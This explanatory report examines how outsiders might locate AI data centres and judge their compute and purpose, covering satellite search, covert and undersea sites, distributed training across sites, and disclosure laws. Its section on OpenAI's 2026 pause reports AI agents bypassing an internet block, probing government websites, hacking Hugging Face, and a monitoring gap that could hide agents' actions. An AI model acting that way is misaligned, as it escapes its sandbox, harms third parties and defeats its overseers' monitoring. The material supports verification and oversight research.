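In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim estimated with 70 per cent confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Suppose a program searches a million buildings, including all of these data centres. If it recognises every data centre but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings, it will produce about 10,000 false matches.

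| | 335 data centres | 1,325 data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 335 | 1,325 |
| False alarms | 9,997 | 9,987 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3% | 12% |

Although the program is right about 99 per cent of the buildings, between 88 and 97 per cent of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one building in 750, or one in 3,000 if there are only 335 data centres. Pilz and Heim's range was probably too low even in 2023, and companies have built many more data centres since. If 4,000 of the million buildings were data centres, 29 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

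Such a search is still useful despite the false alarms. One person spending ten minutes on each could check 10,000 in about ten months. At SkyFi's minimum of $15 for an archive image, a second picture of every flagged building would cost $150,000. If the second check also wrongly passed 1 per cent of ordinary buildings, about 100 false alarms would remain, and 77 to 93 per cent of all remaining alarms would be correct.

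That calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. But a hospital with an unusually large chiller plant might pass both the first check and a thermal check because of its chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, but a large hospital also draws a lot of power day and night, and an analyst outside the country would probably not have the records.

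Narrowing the search in advance helps as much as a better classifier. If Madison County had 20,000 buildings, a classifier with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 200 ordinary ones, few enough to check in a week. Epoch AI used the news report about Amazon to narrow its search.

Cryptocurrency mines can cause false alarms that no check of a building's cooling and power would rule out, because they are also full of computers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, well above the size at which a data centre stands out.

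## Could a state hide a large AI data centre?

A covert data centre is one that its owner or government has not declared and is trying to hide. Most of the AI compute that analysts have not located belongs to companies that are not trying to hide it.

Epoch AI argues that a gigawatt-scale site is very hard to keep secret. Thousands of people from several organisations build it, and nobody can vet them all thoroughly. About 3,000 workers were on site at Abilene in July 2025. The cooling equipment also has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI therefore considers it somewhat misleading to compare AI development, as people often do, to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

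Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its data centres, outsiders cannot rule out a hidden one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They expect that nobody will trace about a million AI chips to an owner, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

These conclusions are compatible because they concern data centres of different sizes. The million H100-equivalents planned for Abilene are ten times the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. A site with 100,000 would need about 84 MW of IT power with Nvidia's B200, 145 MW with the H100 or 200 MW with Huawei's Ascend 910C.

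A hidden data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so Epoch AI expects the largest run of late 2027 to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A hidden site that stayed at 100,000 would fall further behind the leaders every year, but it could still train increasingly capable models because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for any given ability.

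### Workers, cooling and untraced chips

The Manhattan Project gives mixed support to Epoch AI's point about workers. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the American public did not learn what they were making until August 1945, but Soviet spies had been reporting from inside it for years. A government can hide a huge project from the public much more easily than from a determined rival.

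The argument from cooling is stronger, because a data centre must release its heat however loyal its workers are. Cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI itself mentions that a data centre can release its hot water into a river, though American law restricts this. The evidence also comes entirely from sites whose owners were not trying to hide them, so it shows that analysts can recognise an ordinary AI data centre, but not how often they would miss a disguised one.

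A state could exceed Koopmanschap and Barten's limit by also filling a hidden site with chips that analysts have traced to an owner but not to a building. A better limit for any one state is the number of chips it has or could obtain, minus those that outsiders have located.

The limit is also far above what a single hidden site would probably hold, since the untraced chips must have many owners. A company that moved 100,000 chips to a secret site would have less computing to sell, which might show in its accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not study active concealment in depth. Their claim that hidden sites "cannot be ruled out" reflects the limits of the evidence and is not an estimate of how likely such a site is.

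### What a covert site would still need

A hidden data centre would need the same things as any other, and each of them could attract attention even without satellite images.

| Need | Who or what might notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, smuggling investigations, a chip registry | Outsiders know less about chips that a state makes itself |
| Other equipment | Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment | Much of it also goes to ordinary buildings |
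| Power | Electricity records, fuel deliveries | The state may control the records |
| Release of heat | Thermal sensors | Many factories are hot too |
| People | Whistleblowers, interviews, hiring records | Speaking out may be dangerous |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a monitor would have few places to watch. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

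Tracking chips from outside works less well in China, which makes some of its own AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 653,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, equivalent to about 496,000 H100s. Estimates of chip sales are often off by more than 20 per cent. If Huawei shipped 20 per cent more than estimated, the extra chips would be equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, enough to fill a site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

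Electricity use could also reveal a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests looking for unexplained consumption, much as economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth. That comparison would be too coarse to detect a single data centre in a large country. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 GW is about 2.5 per cent of China's power generation capacity and 90 per cent of Britain's. A site drawing 200 MW would therefore amount to less than 0.02 per cent of China's capacity and 0.6 per cent of Britain's.

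Local records would reveal more. An electricity company would notice a steady 10 MW load, though Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. A foreign government would need cooperation or espionage to see the records. The records would also leave out a site that generated its own power, although its power plant might expose the site, as the exhaust at Southaven shows.

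*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes infrared images as particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because computers give off so much heat. But heat alone does not show whether a site is a data centre or a factory. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, and vibration could reveal underground activity. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these instruments as a way to confirm a suspicion, since someone must first place them near the site.

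People may be the best source of evidence of a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note that both have strong precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and searches of financial data for signs of hiring or chip rental. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the public statements and private documents of companies that supply data centres could reveal an undeclared one.

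The longer a state tries to hide a data centre, the more likely it is that somebody will expose it. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent each month, independent of other months, the total chance would be 26 per cent over six months and 71 per cent over two years. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, and it probably varies a lot between countries.

### Underground and undersea sites

Some companies already run data centres underground. Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mine on the Norwegian coast, and Green Mountain runs a site in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. Both use cold fjord water for cooling, so they don't need the rows of chillers that make Abilene easy to recognise. An analyst who looked only for outdoor cooling equipment would miss sites like these, but outsiders know about them because their owners sell space in them. These examples don't show that a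 large data centre could stay secret, since a new underground site would still need excavation, roads and power.

The best-known undersea data centre is about 10 kilometres off Shanghai, beside a wind farm that supplies most of its electricity. Reports often give its size as 24 MW, but this is the planned capacity, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). The developers are building it in two phases, and the first, now in operation, has a capacity of 2.3 MW, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026).

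The owners have not disclosed which chips the site uses. Even with Nvidia's B200s, 2.3 MW would support only about 2,700 H100-equivalents, and the full 24 MW about 29,000. The first phase has 192 racks, or about 12 kW per rack, which is typical of an ordinary data centre and far below what Nvidia's AI racks draw.

China's offshore wind-powered underwater data centre shows that engineers can run computers at sea, but it doesn't test whether anyone could hide them there, because the project was never secret and the site is not fully underwater. offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts 'World's First' Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) reports that an agreement was signed in June 2025, the Chinese government announced that October that construction was complete, and operations began in 2026.

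*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a large model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that the site would need 150 to 200 MW, spread across 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. Each capsule would be larger than any fully submerged one that independent observers have confirmed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and repairs would be the main obstacle.

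From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. Fewer than 1 per cent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. However, the capsule held no AI chips, and failed servers had to stay off until Microsoft raised it. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

Large training runs need much more attention. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have about one every half hour. Fixing a faulty connection often means unplugging or cleaning a part by hand.

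Teague and colleagues conclude that monitors would have the best chance of noticing an undersea site during construction or repair. To install a single module for the Shanghai project, for example, the builders moved it 220 kilometres by sea and lowered it from a crane ship between steel piles in the seabed. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large site would need.

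Satellites would probably detect little once a site was running. They have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW, some 30 to 40 times the power of the data centre in the study. Teague and colleagues think thermal satellites would miss the data centre in most open coastal water. Underwater microphones might pick it up, but only from fairly close, and its sound would be hard to distinguish from that of other electrical equipment.

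*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned in 2025 that undersea sites would be hard to find through inspections and similar methods. Teague and colleagues accept that the risk is real but think a state hiding a data centre is unlikely to choose the sea. In their view, an underground site would be much easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still to set up without attracting attention, though they add that a site on land may be easier to detect once finished.

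### One training run across many sites

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Many chips share the work and normally combine their results after every step, so they need fast connections.

Newer training methods need much less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups combine their changes. Google researchers published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), methods of this kind could in theory work with less than 100 megabits per second between sites, slower than the average American home connection. Servers in a modern data centre exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, at least 4,000 times as fast.

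A state could split its chips across many sites, which would keep the total compute the same while making each building much less conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could contribute to a large training run. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips. With H100s, each site would need about 7 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which a data centre starts to stand out from other buildings. A single site with all 100,000 chips would need 145 MW.

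Splitting the chips across sites also gives investigators more chances to find some of them. If they had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each of 20 sites, independently, they would have an 88 per cent chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). But finding one site would reveal only a twentieth of the chips, and Rahman warns that investigators might not be able to prove it was part of a larger run.

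So far, the largest published run of this kind is much smaller than the runs behind leading models.

| Model | How its developers trained it | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Separate sites with little communication | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | One cluster | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | About 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained with about one eightieth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and one thousandth of that used for Grok 4. It matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, so the slow connections caused little delay. Most other results are for smaller models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls them promising but preliminary, particularly for models with a few billion parameters. *Distributed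 and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that projects to train models across the world had so far aimed mainly to show that this was possible and had paid less attention to performance.

Rahman simulated larger runs and concluded that developers could exceed every compute limit in existing or proposed rules while keeping each site below every proposed reporting threshold. The most important parts of this forecast rely on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, which Rahman extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact numbers very uncertain for runs above 10²⁶ operations.

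In the simulation, efficiency usually falls as the number of copies grows. In one case, the chips did only about 15 per cent as much useful work as they would have at a single site, so a developer would need more than six times as many to compensate. Rahman therefore expects chip tracking to be especially effective against such runs, and also recommends whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

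Companies may have a legitimate reason to link several sites, since this can help them find enough power. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that describes a network of 23 data centres drawing 10 GW in total, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would average about 435 MW, so each would be easy to see. When it launched its database in November 2025, Epoch AI expected most companies to keep training each model at a single site for another two years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough.

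### What satellites found and missed in Iran

Governments have searched for secret nuclear plants for decades, and Iran's two main uranium enrichment plants are examples of how satellite images can be combined with other sources. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at higher levels, a bomb.

At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz and called it a plant for making nuclear fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, then found the site in commercial satellite images. It published them that December and concluded that the site was probably an enrichment plant. The images showed large underground halls that Iran had not yet covered with earth. Inspectors from the International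 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, visited in February 2003. The images confirmed the site and helped show what it was for, but the analysts had learned where to look from the opposition group.

Iran built a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident what it was for. The IAEA later bought commercial images, which showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone with those images could have seen the work years before the announcement, but could not have told from a tunnel what would go inside it.

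Satellite images can also raise false alarms. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, would hold a secret nuclear reactor. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels.

Thermal images may help with sites that analysts already know about. In 2023, researchers and students at Stanford University began testing images from HotSat-1, SatVu's first satellite, alongside ordinary images and other public sources. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement about the project, reports that the team confirmed a dormant North Korean reactor was now probably operating, but doesn't give the measurements. The team already knew where the reactor was, so the result shows that thermal images can reveal activity at a known site, not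 that they can find a hidden one.

The Stanford announcement also explains why searching is difficult. High-resolution satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day, but one analyst can review only about 100, so reviewing even one million a day would take 10,000 analysts. In 2024, no automatic method could tell whether a nuclear site was actively making weapons.

Nuclear programmes are a poor guide to whether a state could hide a large AI data centre. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes past success in detecting them to the difficulty of obtaining material for a bomb and the visibility of large nuclear plants. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial products that companies sell by the million. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, such as the particles of highly enriched uranium that the IAEA found in samples from Natanz in 2003. A data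 centre leaves no comparable trace once its owner has removed the chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Large training runs are easier to detect than research because they need far more power. Iran's uranium centrifuges use little electricity, so a plant like Fordow gives off little heat, whereas a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to shed roughly 100 to 200 MW of heat when its chips ran at full power.

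## Can a data centre's purpose be told from outside?

An analyst who has found a data centre and estimated its compute knows roughly what the site could do, but working out what its users do with it is harder. The table lists six questions about use, the outside evidence that bears on each, and how strong that evidence is.

| Question | Outside evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI, ordinary cloud or cryptocurrency? | Amount of cooling, backup generators | Fairly strong at large sites |
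| Who uses the chips? | Company filings, announcements, leaks | Moderate; images add little |
| Training or inference? | Electricity use over time, network links | Weak |
| What model? | Compute, which limits the size of a training run | Very weak |
| Civilian or military? | Location, owner, public contracts | Weak |
| Careful or reckless? | The developer's own reports, AI agents' behaviour online | None from images |

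Satellite images help mainly with judging whether a data centre houses AI chips, and much less with judging what the chips are calculating, because the site needs the same building, power and cooling for any calculation.

### Evidence that fits every purpose

A piece of evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true by the chance if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither.

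Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 large data centres do mainly military work and 980 do civilian work, and that 95 per cent of each group have rows of chillers. Then 19 military sites and 931 civilian ones have chillers. If an analyst sees chillers at a site, the chance that it is military is 19 ÷ 950, or 2 per cent, the same as before the analyst saw them. A sharper image would make the analyst surer that the machines are chillers, but the chance that the site is military would still be 2 per cent.

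Now suppose that 40 per cent of the military sites are next to a military base, compared with 5 per cent of the civilian ones. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 5 = 8. Among the 1,000 sites, 8 military and 49 civilian ones are next to a base, so the chance that a site next to a base is military is 8 ÷ 57, or 14 per cent. That is seven times the starting figure of 2 per cent, but the site is still probably civilian.

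The answer also depends on how common the analyst assumes military sites are. If half of all the sites were military, the same base next door would raise the chance that this one is military to 89 per cent. Two governments can therefore read the same image correctly and reach opposite conclusions because one was more suspicious to begin with.

### AI, ordinary cloud or cryptocurrency

Sparse cooling usually indicates ordinary cloud computing, as in the north zone at Horinger. Without an image of the cooling, an analyst in 2024 should have assumed that a data centre was an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart cite a Goldman Sachs estimate from that year that more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI.

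The cooling test is much less reliable if the owner wants to mislead outsiders. Some H100s need only air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference in cooling equipment fairly easily. The test also fails on Amazon's standard buildings, which are not disguised.

Cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell from AI data centres, but backup generators may help. Mine owners have little reason to buy enough generators for the whole site, because a power cut loses them only some income and they may switch the mine off anyway when electricity is expensive. However, the largest AI data centres increasingly lack full backup power too, so a shortage of generators is becoming weaker evidence of mining.

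### Who uses the chips

Different companies may build a data centre, own its chips and use them, as Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI do at Abilene. Images don't show these relationships. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or what share they use, because the rental deals are often secret.

Epoch AI lists the user of Google's Omaha site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", meaning Google's AI laboratory. The chips are Google's own, but Google also uses such chips to run its products and rents them to other companies. What Epoch AI can see at the site would fit any mix of laboratory work, Google products and rentals.

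A data centre can change users without any building work. When one customer's contract ends, the owner can erase the data and give the next customer access to the same machines. Satellite images from before and after would look the same, even if the first customer was a drug company and the second an army.

Owners also hide behind companies with unfamiliar names. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* investigates a 600-acre (2.4 square kilometre) project in Piqua, Ohio. The developer was J5 LLC, and city officials had signed an agreement not to reveal who owned it. Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund, found J5's annual filing in Nevada. The filing listed J5's address as a building at Meta's headquarters and its manager as a former senior lawyer at Facebook (now Meta). Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's questions.

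Nobody has confirmed whether Hatchbo LLC, another company in the same investigation, belongs to Meta. Hatchbo has agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment for ten years. One of its listed officers is a manager at a firm that registers businesses, who also signed J5's papers. The manager is listed as an officer of 77 companies besides J5. Five of those, including Hatchbo, have links to data centre projects, and the other four are confirmed Meta front companies. Hatchbo may well belong to Meta too, but a registration firm has many clients.

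A front company is weak evidence of a sinister purpose because ordinary developers have good reasons to use one. According to Hunterbrook, a front company protects a developer's reputation and keeps its plans from competitors and investors. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) adds that a famous buyer can drive up the price of land. McEntush wrote it for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but also criticises the practice. In Hood County, Texas, a developer asked officials to support a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without telling them who was behind it. By June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas state survey about their use of resources.

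### Training or inference

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while demand for inference rises and falls with users' waking hours. In a simple case, a detailed record of a site's electricity use could distinguish the two. But outsiders rarely have one, and an owner can blur the pattern by giving the chips other work at night. Scher and Thiergart think classifying a chip's work from its power consumption would probably be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the monitors. They think it might be feasible if the monitors had temporary access to the site's code and could learn what each kind of work looks like.

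Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its good attempts. Making those attempts is inference, so part of a training run can look like ordinary use of a finished model.

A data centre far from most users can still run a chatbot for them, so a remote location does not show that it is used for training. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal can go 4,000 km and back in 40 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice that delay.

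Fast network links between sites are better evidence of training, because a company may need them to train one model in several places. Google did this with the largest version of its first Gemini model. But cloud companies also link their sites to copy customers' data and to keep services running when one site fails. The cables usually run underground, so an image may show only the trench before builders fill it in.

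Networks inside the building would be more useful. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting them so that chips in a group of, for example, 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the site. Such a site could still answer users' questions but would be inefficient for training a large model across many groups. Inspectors would have to go inside to check the restriction.

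### What model

A site's computing capacity limits the size of the training run it could carry out. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site can do 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), that comes to about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If training ran at a third of peak speed, an assumed figure, the total would be about 10²⁷, or twice Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

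This limit is a poor guide to what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would achieve as much in two years as a run of about 9 × 10²⁷ does today, on the same hardware. The limit doesn't show whether the model writes software, designs proteins or controls drones, which depends on the data and the training method. The Omaha chips may also have trained many small models, or none.

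Even a finished model may leave no sign outside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Civilian or military

Guards, private power plants and military neighbours can all look like signs of military intent. Each also has an ordinary explanation.

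**Fences and guards.** Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $2.6 billion for a 100 MW site. Any owner would want to protect equipment worth that much. Nearly every large data centre has a guarded perimeter, so seeing one is almost no evidence of the site's purpose (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

**Off-grid power.** Developers build private power plants to avoid a long wait for a grid connection, so having one doesn't show that an owner wants to keep electricity use out of the grid operator's records. McEntush reports that requests from large new customers to join Texas' main grid rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The state then froze new permits. In an entry quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI suggested that xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across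 the state line in Mississippi "possibly to get faster approval". Epoch AI expects almost every data centre to connect to the grid eventually. A site that stayed off the grid for years despite spare capacity nearby would be more unusual.

A data centre's location on or beside a military base is evidence of military use, but not necessarily of military AI. Armed forces also need computers for pay, supplies and communications, and Scher and Thiergart note that some data centres run governments' classified networks. They advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because this would make an agreement on AI much harder to check.

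Military work can also happen in an ordinary commercial building. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense awarded cloud computing contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the biggest owners of AI chips. A rival that looked only at military bases would miss this work, but if it treated every building those companies own as military, it would be wrong about most of them.

Analysts can also exaggerate a threat by counting the same clue twice. In the made-up example, a base next door raised the chance of military use from 2 to 14 per cent. Suppose the analyst then notices a high fence and doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 25 per cent. If the fence belongs to the base, the chance should stay at 14 per cent.

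### Careful or reckless: OpenAI's pause

A careful developer and a reckless one can use identical buildings. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, for example, was a large change to the company's work that required no change to anything a satellite could photograph.

On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools.

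The public learned of the pause from OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI therefore seems to count from 20 September, when it stopped the first run.

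The restart was even less visible. OpenAI disclosed it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. By then the company had been training its most advanced models again for 22 days. These news reports all rely on OpenAI's statements about the pause, and none mentions an outside sign of it, such as a fall in electricity use.

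Outsiders did see some of the behaviour that worried people. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The evidence covered the agents' internet activity over the summer and did not show whether any data centre was training a model.

A pause in training need not lower a site's power use, for three reasons:

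- **Other work continues.** The September pause covered only the most capable models. During an earlier two-week pause, OpenAI kept up smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
- **Customers may be waiting for the chips.** Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of compute. Chips freed nine days later could have helped with that shortage, if OpenAI was able to move the work to them.
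- **Safety work uses chips too.** OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on having AI agents search its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

Even if an analyst had seen a site's power use fall, a pause in research would have been only one possible explanation, because data centres are starting to agree to use less electricity when the grid is short. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* describes a 3.2 GW agreement for a campus that OpenAI plans in Georgia, under which the site could cut its demand by 1 GW. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reports that the company has promised such cuts in emergencies at all the American campuses it develops directly. McEntush writes that regulators in Texas approved a 760 MW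 campus beside a gas plant on condition that it could reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request. A data centre that cooled down on a very hot afternoon would more likely be reducing its demand for the grid's sake than pausing research.

Evidence about how careful OpenAI was came from people with access to its systems. The Straits Times reports that the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

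## Why are AI products and weapons visible when development is not?

AI products and weapons are easier to see than AI development because they have to be used outside the data centre for their owners to get much value from them. A chatbot earns money only if customers can reach it, and anyone who pays for access can test what it does.

A new missile becomes visible because an army has to fire it on a test range, train crews to use it and station it where it might be needed, mostly outdoors. Governments also show weapons on purpose, because a weapon deters only enemies who know about it.

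Development leaves much less to see because its main product is a file of parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Development also produces knowledge, such as which training methods worked. The developer's staff can use both the file and the knowledge inside the company, for example to write software or build the next model.

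Secrecy also has advantages. Rivals could copy a published method, and an enemy could prepare for a military system once it knew what the system could do. Some weapons therefore stay as hidden as research, such as tools for breaking into computers, which stop working once the target fixes the flaw they exploit.

Companies give up some of this secrecy when they need to persuade people. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are not too dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Ordinary customers would get a weaker version, so even a released product may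 not show everything its developer can do.

Accidents also expose some unfinished work. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Inquirer (2026). The victim of a break-in may notice it even if the developer doesn't disclose it, but outsiders get no such clue from models that stay inside their test environment.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

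On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and the public learned of the models' ability from this announcement. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

How far outsiders can check such a statement depends on what the developer releases with it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why the HAWK attack is easier to check. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code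 can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the claimed speed-up.

The December announcement included neither code nor proof, but there was some indirect support for it. Both companies brought forward their own move to newer cryptographic standards, which takes effort, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the US government.

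Outsiders can learn even less from a developer's silence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but would struggle to prove that it lacks one.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws could make outsiders less dependent on voluntary statements, but the main ones in force in 2026 apply mostly at release.

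| Law | Duties at release | Duties without a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a report on the model; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | Large developers publish a general safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| European Union's AI Act | Keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the training data | For a model intended for the EU market, notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations |
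| China's rules on generative AI services | Register services that could influence public opinion and assess their security | None under these rules if the developer does not offer the service to the public |

The California summaries and the European notifications go to officials, who may know about a model before the public does. A company could therefore use a model to write its own software and comply with all three laws without the public learning that the model existed. The European law also exempts systems that are exclusively for military use.

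### What a picture shows of an autonomous weapon

Weapons are visible as objects, but the software that would let one choose its own targets is as hidden as any other model.

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked retreating forces in Libya in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

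The panel did not explain how it knew the drones had attacked in that mode, or say that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Nobody has settled the question publicly. Photographs can identify a Kargu-2 by its airframe, which is the same whether a person or a program picks the target.

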